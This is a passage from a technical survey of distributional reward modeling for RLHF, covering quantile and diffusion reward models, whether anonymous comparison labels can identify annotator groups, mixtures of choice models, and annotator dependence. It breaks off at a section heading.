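Quantiles describe a distribution without assuming its shape. The quantile Q(τ) is the value that a share τ of the ratings fall below, so Q(0.5) is the median. If a reward model predicted enough quantiles for the blunt answer, those up to τ = 0.4 would lie around 1.5 and the rest around 4.5. The jump between them would reveal the two groups of ratings.

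Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, proposes a model of this kind and describes it as representing conflicting preferences by "distinct modes in the distribution". The model has two stages. It first predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A second network then reads the prompt and gives each attribute m a weight gₘ. The combined quantiles are

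Q(τ) = Σₘ gₘ · Qₘ(τ).

Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but a mixture averages densities, whereas this formula averages quantiles. The difference can decide whether there are two peaks. Suppose one attribute's scores follow N(−2, 1), the other's follow N(2, 1), and both have a weight of one half. If z(τ) is the standard normal quantile, the two attributes have quantiles −2 + z(τ) and 2 + z(τ). Their average is

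½ (−2 + z(τ)) + ½ (2 + z(τ)) = z(τ),

which is the quantile function of N(0, 1). This distribution has a single peak at 0, with a density of 0.40. The true mixture has peaks very close to −2 and 2 and a valley at 0, where its density is only 0.05. Averaging the quantiles has put the peak at the bottom of the valley.

The same thing happens whenever the attributes' distributions are normal, however far apart they are. Two peaks can remain if each attribute's distribution already has two. But when the groups' shares differ between attributes, averaging can add a false peak. Suppose 40% of annotators give a low score on helpfulness and 60% give a low score on harmlessness. With equal weights, the quantiles between 0.4 and 0.6 average a high helpfulness score with a low harmlessness score, which creates a third peak in the middle.

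Averaging quantiles also implicitly assumes that the annotators who score a response lowest on one attribute score it lowest on all the others. This is the aligned population again, with attributes in place of prompts. When the assumption holds, the formula gives the correct distribution of annotators' weighted total scores, but it gives the wrong one if the people who find a response most helpful are also the ones who find it most harmful.

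Dorka's experiments did not test for distinct modes. On RewardBench, the quantile model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for a similar model with one score per attribute. The test used only the mean of each predicted distribution, so it shows that the model works well as an ordinary reward model. Dorka suspects the small gain comes from handling conflicting labels better.

The other experiment trained two language models with reinforcement learning. The first maximized the mean reward. The second maximized E[−exp(−λr)], which penalizes responses with a substantial chance of a very low reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second model had higher rewards at the lowest quantiles and a similar mean. However, the quantile model supplied both the reward and the evaluation, and the result concerns the lower tail of the distribution, not the number of peaks.

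Dorka did not train on several conflicting annotations of the same response, leaving that to future work. Much of the spread the quantile model learned may therefore come from differences between responses that its simple linear layers could not distinguish.

### More peaks where annotators disagree more

*Diffusion Reward Models* criticizes normal curves and fixed sets of quantiles as too restrictive. Its model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a reward remains. Repeating this many times gives a sample of rewards, which can have any number of peaks.

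Besides the single example with several clusters, the study compared the predicted distributions with individual annotations from HelpSteer2. The predictions had more peaks for responses that annotators disagreed about more. This is the most direct evidence so far that peaks in a reward model's output are related to human disagreement. But like Zhang and colleagues' results, it concerns one response at a time, so it does not show that peaks on different prompts correspond to the same people.

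How developers prepare the training data can also produce peaks. One version of the model learns from pairs of responses without ratings, so developers give the preferred response in each pair an artificial reward of 0.5 and the other −0.5. If similar responses win some comparisons and lose others, their artificial rewards form two peaks, one point apart. This could happen even if all annotators agreed, because some of those responses may have been paired with weaker ones.

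## What can be recovered from choices between two responses?

Comparison labels contain almost no information that modal regression can use. Each label is 1 if the annotator chose response a and 0 if the annotator chose response b. From the labels for any one pair, a developer can learn only p(a, b), the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a. The developer can sometimes still recover groups, but only by combining many pairs and making strong assumptions about how people choose.

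### The mode is the majority vote

The mode of the label is 1 if p(a, b) is above one half and 0 if it is below. This is the majority's choice, and it is the same whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so the mode doesn't show whether there is a minority or how large it is. The mean of the label is p(a, b), which is everything that comparison labels can show about a pair.

Searching for every peak doesn't help recover the groups. With a small bandwidth, a kernel density estimate has peaks at 0 and 1 for any pair on which annotators disagreed. The same two peaks appear whether two groups are opposed or a single group finds the choice hard. The area under each peak is the share of annotators who chose that response, so the areas give the same information as the mean.

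Many developers already train on modes, because they merge several annotators' labels into a majority vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compared Bradley-Terry models trained on majority votes with models trained on the share of annotators who chose each response. With MultiPref as training data, majority votes gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% versus 71.7%) but lower accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (57.1% versus 59.3%). The average squared error of the predicted probabilities on PPE-P was 0.295 with majority votes and 0.236 with shares. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25, so the model trained on majority votes was badly overconfident.

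### The 60/40 split as a choice

Suppose annotators compare the blunt medical answer with a cautious version. In one population, the 60% who like bluntness always choose the blunt answer, and the other 40% always choose the cautious one. A second population has no groups. Everyone values the blunt answer 0.41 more than the cautious one and chooses with Bradley-Terry noise, so they pick the blunt answer 60% of the time.

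If each annotator labels the pair once, the probability that k of n labels favor the blunt answer is

C(n, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

in both populations. No statistic computed from the labels can tell the populations apart, however large n is. A Bradley-Terry model learns a lead of 0.41 either way. With τ = 1, this lead multiplies the blunt answer's odds by 1.5, which suits everyone in the uniform population and nobody in the divided one.

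### What anonymous labels leave undetermined

Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly how much such labels leave open. In their model, an annotator who looks at a pair may prefer the first response (+1), prefer the second (−1) or have no strict preference (0). The last case covers ties, refusals and responses that the annotator cannot compare. Because the interface demands a choice, annotators without a preference toss a fair coin. Three quantities describe the population:

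- μ, the aggregate preference, is the average of these answers over all annotators.
- D, the persistent disagreement, is again the variance of the annotator types' average answers.
- U, the undecided share, is the probability of having no strict preference.

An anonymous label favors the first response with probability (1 + μ)/2, so the labels determine μ. The theorem describes what they leave open. Every combination of D and U that satisfies

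0 ≤ U ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ D ≤ 1 − U − μ²

is compatible with the same labels, and no other combination is possible. If 60% of labels favor the blunt answer, μ is 0.2. The undecided share could then be anything from 0 to 0.8, and the persistent disagreement anything from 0 to 0.96.

The limits follow from a bound on each type's average answer, which lies between −(1 − q) and 1 − q if the type is undecided with probability q. Averaging over types gives |μ| ≤ 1 − U. Squaring a number between −1 and 1 does not increase its size, so the mean of the types' squared average answers, which equals D + μ², is also at most 1 − U. To show that every allowed combination can occur, Saravanan and colleagues construct one population with a single type, where D is zero, and another with three types, where D reaches its upper limit. Mixtures of the two cover the values in between.

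An even split could come from three very different populations:

| Population behind a 50/50 split | D | U | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group whose members give either answer equally often | 0 | 0 | Treat the disagreement as noise |
| Two equal groups that always give opposite answers | 1 | 0 | Personalize |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | Ask for more information or abstain |

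Any test for distinguishing two of these populations from anonymous comparison labels must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. In a simulation with 512 labels per pair, a rule that used only those labels chose the right action about as often as chance would. A "no preference" button would reveal U directly, and repeated labels from the same annotator would reveal D.

Assuming that undecided annotators flip a fair coin is generous. If they tended to pick the longer response, the labels would not even determine μ, because indecision would look like a preference for length. However, the theorem is pessimistic in assuming nothing about how a type's preferences on one pair relate to its preferences on another, since a reward function connects them.

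### Looking for modes in the latent rewards

The rewards behind the labels can have peaks that the labels can't show. Siththaranjan and colleagues try to estimate the distribution of those rewards with distributional preference learning (DPL), which trains a network to output a distribution of rewards for each response. Training maximizes the probability that a reward drawn from the chosen response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected response's.

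One version outputs a normal curve with mean m(a) and standard deviation s(a). If an annotator chooses a over b, the loss is

−log Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The categorical version outputs probabilities q₁(a), …, q_n(a) for n evenly spaced rewards u₁ < … < u_n. Its loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ(a) · qⱼ(b) · cᵢⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if uᵢ > uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

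Only the categorical version can represent two peaks, but any peaks it finds may be artifacts of how the rewards are spaced. Its loss depends on the order of the rewards, not on the distances between them, so the even spacing is a convention. Stretching the middle of the scale could turn one peak into two without changing the loss.

The comparisons may not determine the probabilities either. With only two possible rewards, low and high, the predicted probability that a beats b simplifies to

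½ + ½ · (h(a) − h(b)),

where h is the share of annotators who value a response highly. If 60% choose the blunt answer over the cautious one, shares of 0.6 and 0.4 fit perfectly. Shares of 1 and 0.8 fit equally well, and they would mean that everyone likes the blunt answer.

Both versions also draw the rewards for a and b independently, even though the same annotator judges both. Someone who values the blunt answer highly will probably give the cautious one a low value, and DPL cannot represent that correlation.

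Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values a response a below 0.8 at a. From 0.8 upwards, half of the annotators value it at 2a and the other half at 0, so the true rewards have two peaks. DPL correctly predicted a high variance for these responses, but a high variance does not show that DPL can find two groups.

They then used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. To measure the effect of hiding which standard applied, they calculated

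r² = Var[m(a)] / (Var[m(a)] + E[s(a)²]),

with m(a) and s(a) as the mean and standard deviation of the predicted distribution. A low r² means that much of the variation in reward comes from something the model cannot see.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

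The r² value is lowest for the combined data in both versions, so DPL can detect that a dataset mixes two standards. But the two versions give 0.89 and 0.63 for the same helpfulness data, which means r² depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. A developer could use it to compare datasets but not to measure how much annotators disagree.

Even an imperfect estimate of spread can be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Categorical DPL did so 32% of the time when it scored each answer by its mean reward, but only 13% when it used the 1% quantile. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with either score, compared with 68% for the standard model. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when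 DPL recovers the true distribution of rewards.

### Fixing the scale with anchor labels

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* shows that the normal version also has a scaling problem, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all its predictions unchanged. For example, the response with the higher mean is chosen 76% of the time whether the means are one point apart with standard deviations of 1 or ten points apart with standard deviations of 10. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute spread of rewards. If all responses have the same mean, comparisons give no information about spread, because every choice probability is 50%.

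The proposed remedy adds two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual responses. They record whether the reward reaches a lower threshold t₁ and a higher threshold t₂, which amounts to grading the response as bad, normal or good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching the two thresholds, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). If the rewards follow a normal curve, its standard deviation and mean are

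s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + s · z₁.

Two anchors are therefore enough to identify both quantities for every response.

The solution is correct only if the curve is normal. For the blunt answer, with thresholds at 2 and 4, about 66% of ratings reach the lower threshold and 50% reach the higher one. The formulas give a mean of 4.06 and a standard deviation of 4.88, but the true values are 3.3 and 1.55. Few ratings lie between the thresholds, and a single normal curve can fit that only if it is very wide. More thresholds would reveal the two peaks, but a label with many thresholds is a rating.

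In the experiments, the anchors came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. The table shows accuracy for models built on Llama-3.2-3B, with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Training data and benchmark | Bradley-Terry | Normal curve | Normal curve with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
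| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Anchors considerably improved accuracy on RewardBench, and half of the anchor data produced most of the gain. They made less difference on PPE-P. The other models had no access to the outside judgments, so some of the improvement may come from extra information about quality rather than a better-defined scale. Because each response received only one outside score, the anchors can set the scale but contain no information about how much people differ.

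### Why the average and the variance are out of reach

Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about annotators, no method can learn even the ranking of responses by the groups' average reward, which a developer might settle for instead of finding the groups. The result holds for any continuous choice model with at least two responses and two groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues earlier proved a version for annotators who never make mistakes.

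For the three groups who judge summaries by length, medium summaries have the lowest average reward. Yet the groups' pooled choices are identical to those of a uniform population that slightly prefers medium summaries, so no method can rank medium summaries correctly for both populations from the pooled choices alone.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that no M-estimator can use anonymous labels to consistently estimate the variance, across groups, of the difference in reward between two responses. An M-estimator minimizes a loss averaged over the data, and it is consistent if its estimate approaches the correct value as the data grow. Bradley-Terry training and both versions of DPL are M-estimators. The spread that DPL estimates therefore depends on its assumptions about the shape and independence of the rewards.

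This result also implies that no M-estimator can recover the groups from anonymous comparisons in every population, because the variance can be calculated from each group's share and reward difference. Shirali and colleagues note that extra assumptions might make the groups identifiable, and that two labels from the same person are enough to estimate the variance.

### Mixtures over five or more responses

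Some populations are easier to recover because the same few groups judge many responses. Suppose there are two groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and n responses to one prompt. Each group has n − 1 unknown rewards, since only differences between rewards matter, and the groups' shares of the population add one more unknown. The total is 2n − 1 unknowns, and there are n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities. Four responses give 6 probabilities for 7 unknowns. The probabilities first outnumber the unknowns at five responses, with 10 for 9.

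These equations are nonlinear, so having enough of them does not guarantee a single solution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, settled the question of uniqueness for two groups. They rewrote the equations as polynomials and used computer algebra to examine one numerical example with five responses. The example had exactly one solution, apart from swapping the names of the two groups. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this conclusion to almost all other cases with five responses, and induction extends it to cases with more than five.

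Such a mixture is called generically identifiable. The exceptions have measure zero, so rewards and shares drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never produce one. The theorem covers only two groups, and it doesn't provide an efficient way to find them or an estimate of how much data that would take.

The number of comparisons required could be enormous, because the evidence for a second group is that the pooled log-odds are not exactly additive across pairs. In the earlier example of two groups with rewards (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4), each pair would need around 150,000 comparisons before the mismatch reached twice its standard error, while MultiPref has four labels per pair. A developer could pool information across prompts, but only by assuming that the groups' reward functions follow some common pattern.

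The exceptions also include a natural kind of disagreement. Suppose the groups' rewards are mirror images, so that if one group prefers a response by some margin, the other group dislikes it by the same margin. Let Δ be the first group's reward difference for a pair. With shares of 60% and 40%, the probability of choosing the first response is

0.6 · σ(Δ) + 0.4 · (1 − σ(Δ)) = 0.2 · σ(Δ) + 0.8 · ½.

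The right-hand side describes a population in which 20% have the first group's preferences and 80% are indifferent. It also describes a single group whose members guess at random 80% of the time. The equation holds for every pair, so adding more responses does not help distinguish these populations.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that binary choices do not identify the distribution of preferences. Their proof uses groups of equal size with exactly opposite preferences, so every choice probability is one half, however strong the preferences are.

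### What a third option adds

A choice among three responses can separate populations that look identical on every pair. Suppose annotators see the blunt answer, the answer that everybody scores 3 and the cautious version. The first group values them at 4.5, 3 and 1.5, and the second at 1.5, 3 and 4.5, so the two are mirror images. In the standard model for such choices, the multinomial logit, the probability of choosing a response is

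exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the responses on offer. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

| Choice | 60% like bluntness, 40% like caution | 20% like bluntness, 80% are indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt over middle | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Middle over cautious | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Blunt over cautious | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Blunt, from all three | 48.7% | 42.4% |
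| Middle, from all three | 17.5% | 30.2% |
| Cautious, from all three | 33.8% | 27.4% |

When offered all three answers, annotators with strong opposing preferences rarely choose the middle one, whereas indifferent annotators choose it a third of the time. Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish these two populations, however many are collected. But if 200 annotators each chose once from all three answers, the share who picked the middle one would be enough to identify the right population about 98% of the time.

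Several theorems cover mixtures of two groups when annotators choose from more than two responses. *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Tang, 2020) studies groups of unequal size and reviews an earlier result by Chierichetti and colleagues for equal groups. The results for pairs only, for choices from three only and for full rankings are from Zhang and colleagues. They model a full ranking with Plackett-Luce, which treats it as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on.

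| Data | Minimum number of responses | Group shares | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 5 | Any | Measure zero |
| Choices from three only | 4 | Any | Measure zero |
| Choices from two and from three | 3 | Equal | None |
| Choices from sets of every size | 3 | Any | Measure zero |
| Full rankings | 4 | Any | Measure zero |

Tang also gives an algorithm for groups of unequal size if their shares are known. It requires annotators to choose from the full set of n responses and from sets with one response left out. The number of choices needed grows as n³/ε², where ε is the permitted relative error. The guarantee depends on an unproved assumption that mixtures over some fixed number of responses are always identifiable. Tang conjectures that four responses are enough.

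Chidambaram and colleagues go beyond two groups. They give each annotator a vector β of preferences, for example for relevance, detail and style, and assume that the reward is

r(x, y) = βᵀψ(x, y),

where ψ(x, y) is a known list of the response's features. The vector β can have any distribution across the population. Using a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues from econometrics, they show that a single choice among three responses from each of infinitely many annotators identifies this distribution, under mild conditions and with enough variety in the features. Annotators only have to name their favorite, not rank the other two.

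Pairs are not enough here because, as the mirror-image calculation shows, pairwise choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the share of annotators at β and the share at −β, whatever the features are. Replacing indifferent annotators with equal numbers at two opposite points therefore leaves these probabilities unchanged, a symmetry that choices among three responses don't have.

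If annotators form K groups, the distribution of β consists of K spikes, one per group, so in this model the modes correspond to groups. But these are modes of the preference vectors, which are not observed, so finding them requires fitting a choice model to the data. Modal regression on the labels would still return the most popular option. Estimating a distribution over β would be much harder with a language model's many learned features than with a few known ones.

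### Why the results do not contradict each other

The positive and negative results rest on different assumptions. Saravanan and colleagues allow any number of types and any pattern of preferences, so nothing about one pair can be inferred from data on another. Shirali and colleagues assume a choice model, but their impossibility results concern methods that must work without restrictions on the population's rewards. The identifiability theorems for pairs assume exactly two groups and at least five responses, and they allow exceptions. Chidambaram and colleagues assume linear rewards and have annotators choose among three responses instead of two.

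All of these positive results also assume that annotators' noise is exactly logistic. This assumption is particularly strong for pairwise data, because a single group with a slightly different noise curve would also produce log-odds that are not additive. A developer who saw a small mismatch would have to rule out that explanation before attributing the mismatch to groups, and anonymous pairwise labels alone may not make this possible.

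Even when every assumption of the theorems holds, we can recover the groups' shares and reward functions but not who belongs to which group. In the 60/40 population, suppose an annotator chooses the blunt answer over the one that everybody scores 3. The probability that this person likes bluntness is 0.6 × 0.82 / 0.56, or about 87%. If the annotator chooses the other answer, the probability that they like caution is about 75%. With only one anonymous label per person, more annotators would improve the estimates of the groups but would not make these assignments more certain.

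## How do preference labels depart from independent draws from one conditional law?

The theory of modal regression and most results about mixtures of choice models assume that labels are independent draws from one conditional law. Real datasets violate this assumption in several ways. Some violations only make an estimate less precise, which recruiting more annotators fixes. Others change the distribution, so more data of the same kind makes a misleading peak clearer instead of removing it.

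### What the assumption requires

"One conditional law" means that all labels for the same prompt and response come from the same distribution p(s | x, y), no matter who gives them or when. "Independent" means that, given the inputs and this distribution, knowing one label does not help predict another.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes a procedure that would meet both conditions, in which each query is answered by an annotator picked uniformly at random. Groups do not violate either condition here, because each label is an independent draw from the mixture and group k has the same weight wₖ on every prompt. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that mainstream reward models rely on labels following a single idealized probability model, often without their developers realizing it.

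### Several labels from one person

Annotators rarely give just one label. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 227 people gave MultiPref's roughly 40,000 labels, an average of about 176 each. Someone who likes blunt answers applies that preference throughout, so their labels are correlated.

This matters only if the developer wants to learn about people outside the pool. If the developer picks one of the 227 annotators at random for each label, the labels are independent draws from the pool's law. But they provide less evidence about the wider population than the same number of labels from different people.

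For a mean, survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. Suppose each annotator gives m labels, and any two labels from the same person have correlation ρ. Each person then contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances to the variance of the average, which makes it larger than for independent labels by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 10,000 labels from 200 annotators, m is 50. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, and the labels carry about as much information about the mean as 926 independent ones. Another 10,000 labels would raise that number to only 962 if they came from the same annotators, but to 1,852 if they came from 200 new ones.

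The design effect is only a rough guide for modes, because dependence between labels affects estimates of a peak's position and size differently. Suppose all members of a group rate blunt answers according to the same normal curve. Fifty ratings from one member then locate the group's peak about as well as one rating from each of 50 members. But those 50 ratings count as only one person's evidence about the group's share of annotators. With 200 annotators, the estimate of a 60% share has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, however many labels each of them gives. In practice, some members of a group are stricter than others, so the precision of the peak's estimated position also depends on how many people took part.

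### Modal regression with dependent data

Some convergence results for modal regression allow dependence. Gong, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Modal Regression on Markov-Dependent Observations*, study data that form a Markov chain, in which each observation depends on the past only through the one before it. They measure error by how far the average density at the predicted values falls short of the density at the true modes. With n observations, their bound on this error is of order

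(n(1 − γ²))^(−1/5),

where γ is 0 for independent data and approaches 1 as the dependence grows stronger. Dependence therefore acts like a smaller sample. If γ is 0.9, 10,000 observations count as 1,900, and the bound is about 39% higher.

*Exponential Inequalities for Some Mixing Processes and Dynamic Systems* (2022) covers a different class of sequences, in which dependence fades quickly as observations get further apart. Collomb and colleagues proved a related result in 1986. All of this work is about the global mode, so it does not show how dependence affects an estimate of every peak.

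Labels from the same annotator also depend on each other. This dependence does not fade as the person keeps labeling, since the fiftieth label is as closely related to the first as the second is, but it ends when the next person starts. If each annotator gives a limited number of labels and new annotators keep arriving, the dependence should only slow convergence. But if the same 200 people keep labeling, the estimate converges to the law of those 200 people.

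### A few people who supply many labels

One prolific annotator can create a peak, because a kernel estimate pools ratings of similar responses and one person can contribute many of them. If that person's ratings are centered four standard deviations from everyone else's and have the same spread, 1.3% of the ratings is just enough for a separate peak. In a pool of 200 annotators, someone who gives three times the average number of ratings supplies 1.5%.

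More labels from the same people would not remove this peak, because it is part of the distribution they produce. The developer would have to limit or reweight each person's contribution, which requires knowing who gave which label.

Developers who add labels from a language model create an extreme version of this problem. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used preference data from Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. One of their training mixtures combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash, so one model supplied 71% of the labels. They also had 10,000 examples that Arena flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Such sources shift the choice probabilities in comparison labels like these, but could form their own peaks in ratings.

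### Annotators matched to prompts

Assigning annotators by expertise makes group weights depend on the prompt. For each MultiPref pair, two of the four annotators had a graduate degree in the relevant field and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. The conditional law then becomes

p(s | x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · pₖ(s | x, y),

with weights wₖ(x) that change from one prompt to the next.

Suppose 80% of doctors, 30% of lawyers and 40% of crowdworkers like bluntness. If doctors give half the ratings for a blunt medical answer, lawyers give half the ratings for a blunt legal answer, and crowdworkers give the rest, then 60% of the medical answer's ratings come from people who like bluntness, but only 35% of the legal answer's do. If the ratings for both answers peak at 4.5 and 1.5, the global mode is 4.5 for the medical answer and 1.5 for the legal one. Modal regression would therefore score blunt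 legal answers lower, although the only difference is who rated them.

A smaller group's peak could also vanish on some prompts because too few of its members received them. A mixture model with constant weights can otherwise keep track of a group whose peak has disappeared, but here it would be wrong about the group's share.

The problem is worst when only one person labels each item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset in which most comparisons had a single labeler. If one annotator labeled all the poetry prompts, we couldn't distinguish that person's taste from the quality of the poems. The paper also notes that in many open datasets, annotators each rate a different subset of responses. If developers choose those subsets at random, the weights stay the same across prompts.

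### Instructions that differ or drift

Different instructions can produce different peaks in the ratings even if all annotators agree. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. If a developer collected ratings this way and merged the two batches, the ratings for a helpful but risky answer could have one peak for each instruction.

Changes over time have a similar effect. Suppose annotators who agree with each other rate an answer near 4, with a standard deviation of 0.3, until the developer asks them to penalize missing caveats more and their ratings fall to about 3. If the ratings fall all at once halfway through data collection, the combined ratings have two peaks. If they fall steadily from 4 to 3 instead, the combined ratings form one wide peak at 3.5, a value that was typical only halfway through. A developer who recorded the batch or date could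 add it to the model's input and estimate a separate conditional law for each one.

Annotators can also interpret the same instruction differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each reading could produce its own peak, corresponding to a set of people, but clearer instructions might make these peaks disappear.

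### Labels that developers discard

Filtering data based on the labels changes their conditional law. For example, the public version of HelpSteer2 lacks the highly disputed responses that Zhang and colleagues restored, so a model fitted to it estimates annotators' opinions of responses they mostly agree about.

Other filters remove particular answers or people. *ResponseRank* ignored ties, which made up 26% of the MultiPref annotations left after filtering by length. For some pairs, a tie may have been the most common answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies preferences about how chatbots use their memories of a user, removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior.

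Such cleaning can be reasonable, but it can also change the results substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been random noise around the same average opinions, the means should have changed much less.

Developers can also change the law on purpose. Driss and colleagues learn a weight for each training example so that the reward model does well on a small, trusted dataset. On science and coding preferences, this reduced the test loss by 15% compared with equal weights. However, if a group of annotators is missing from the trusted dataset, the weights are not chosen to preserve that group's preferences.

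### Correlation within a person reveals stable disagreement

Repeated labels from the same annotator are correlated, which makes them less informative about the mean but also provides the best evidence of groups. Given the annotator's type, the remaining variation is noise, so the labels are independent. The correlation therefore comes only from the shared type, and its size shows how much the types differ.

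Saravanan and colleagues turn this into an exact identity for comparison labels. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be one person's answers to the same question on two occasions, coded +1 or −1, and let m(z) be the average answer of type z. Since the two answers are independent given the type,

E[Y₁Y₂ | z] = m(z)².

Averaging over types gives E[Y₁Y₂] = E[m(z)²]. Subtracting the square of the overall average μ gives

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[m(z)²] − μ² = Var(m(z)) = D,

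where D is the persistent disagreement, which anonymous comparison labels leave undetermined.

The identity can also be written in terms of how often answers differ. The product of two answers is −1 if they differ and +1 if they match, so they differ with probability (1 − E[Y₁Y₂])/2. For two different people this is (1 − μ²)/2, and for one person asked twice it is (1 − μ² − D)/2. Therefore

P(two people differ) − P(one person differs from one occasion to the next) = D/2.

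In the 60/40 example, μ is 0.2. The table gives both probabilities for the two populations that choose the blunt answer over the cautious one 60% of the time. In the last row, the two groups of annotators compare the blunt answer with the response that everyone scores 3.

| Population | Two people differ | One person differs | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose blunt, 40% never do | 0.48 | 0 | 0.96 |
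| No groups, everyone chooses blunt 60% of the time | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Two groups with Bradley-Terry noise | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

A few repeats can distinguish the first two populations. If ten people from the uniform population answered the same question twice, the chance that none of them would change their answer is about 0.1%. For repeats of one question, the correlation in the design effect is ρ = D/(1 − μ²), which is 1 in the split population and 0 in the uniform one.

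Estimating D precisely takes more data. If a developer estimates μ from n anonymous labels and squares it, noise makes the square too large on average. Saravanan and colleagues show that the resulting estimate of D is too low by (1 − μ²)/n. With four labels per pair, as in MultiPref, the error would be 0.24 in the 60/40 example. They also give a corrected estimate. In their simulations, repeat labels identified stable disagreement, but separating noise from indecision also required a "no preference" option.

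The same reasoning works for ratings. If the same person rated the blunt answer twice, the covariance between the two ratings would be 2.16, the part of the variance that comes from the gap between the groups. Covariances between ratings on different prompts show whether the people who liked the blunt answer also liked the joke.

### How consistent real annotators are

Few preference datasets include repeats, and the evidence from those that do is mixed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they re-rated some pairs after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, all the new ratings were within one point of the originals. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33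 for similarity of meaning. This suggests stable differences between people, although alpha is not directly comparable with the share of ratings within one point, and the annotators were rating similarity rather than preference.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" judgments. Stable disagreement may therefore be concentrated in pairs people feel strongly about.

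Ghafouri and colleagues expect the least consistency on unfamiliar or value-laden questions. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked months apart. On such questions, two peaks could come from people who have no settled view.

### Learning from pairs of different questions

Shirali and colleagues estimate disagreement without asking anyone the same question twice. Their data consist of pairs of comparison labels, where the same person gave both labels in a pair. They train a network J to predict the probability that the person chooses the first response in both comparisons. If Δ_q(z) is the reward difference between the two responses in comparison q for type z, the network estimates

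J(q, q′) = E_z[ σ(Δ_q(z)) · σ(Δ_q′(z)) ].

After training, they enter the same comparison twice to get J₁. They then enter it once normally and once with the responses swapped to get J₂. Because σ(Δ) + σ(−Δ) = 1, the sum J₁ + J₂ is the average choice probability, and

Var_z[σ(Δ_q(z))] = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².

This variance is D/4, because coding the answers as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 multiplies the variance by four. Dividing it by σ′(Δ̄)², the squared slope of the logistic function at the average reward difference Δ̄, converts it into a variance of reward differences.

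This last step is an approximation that works poorly for strongly opposed groups. When the two groups compare the blunt answer with the response that everybody scores 3, J₁ is 0.414 and J₂ is 0.149. The formula gives a variance of 1.6, but the true value is 2.2. When they compare the blunt answer with a cautious one that has the opposite ratings, the formula gives 3.8, but the true value is 8.6. The logistic function flattens out at large reward differences, so the choice probabilities change little as preferences get stronger.

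Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct direct preference optimization. In a small simulation with three equally large groups, the ordinary method favored a compromise between the groups, while the corrected method favored the responses with the highest average reward, as intended. The corrected method still trains one language model for everyone and is not designed to find the groups.

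### What two labels per person leave open

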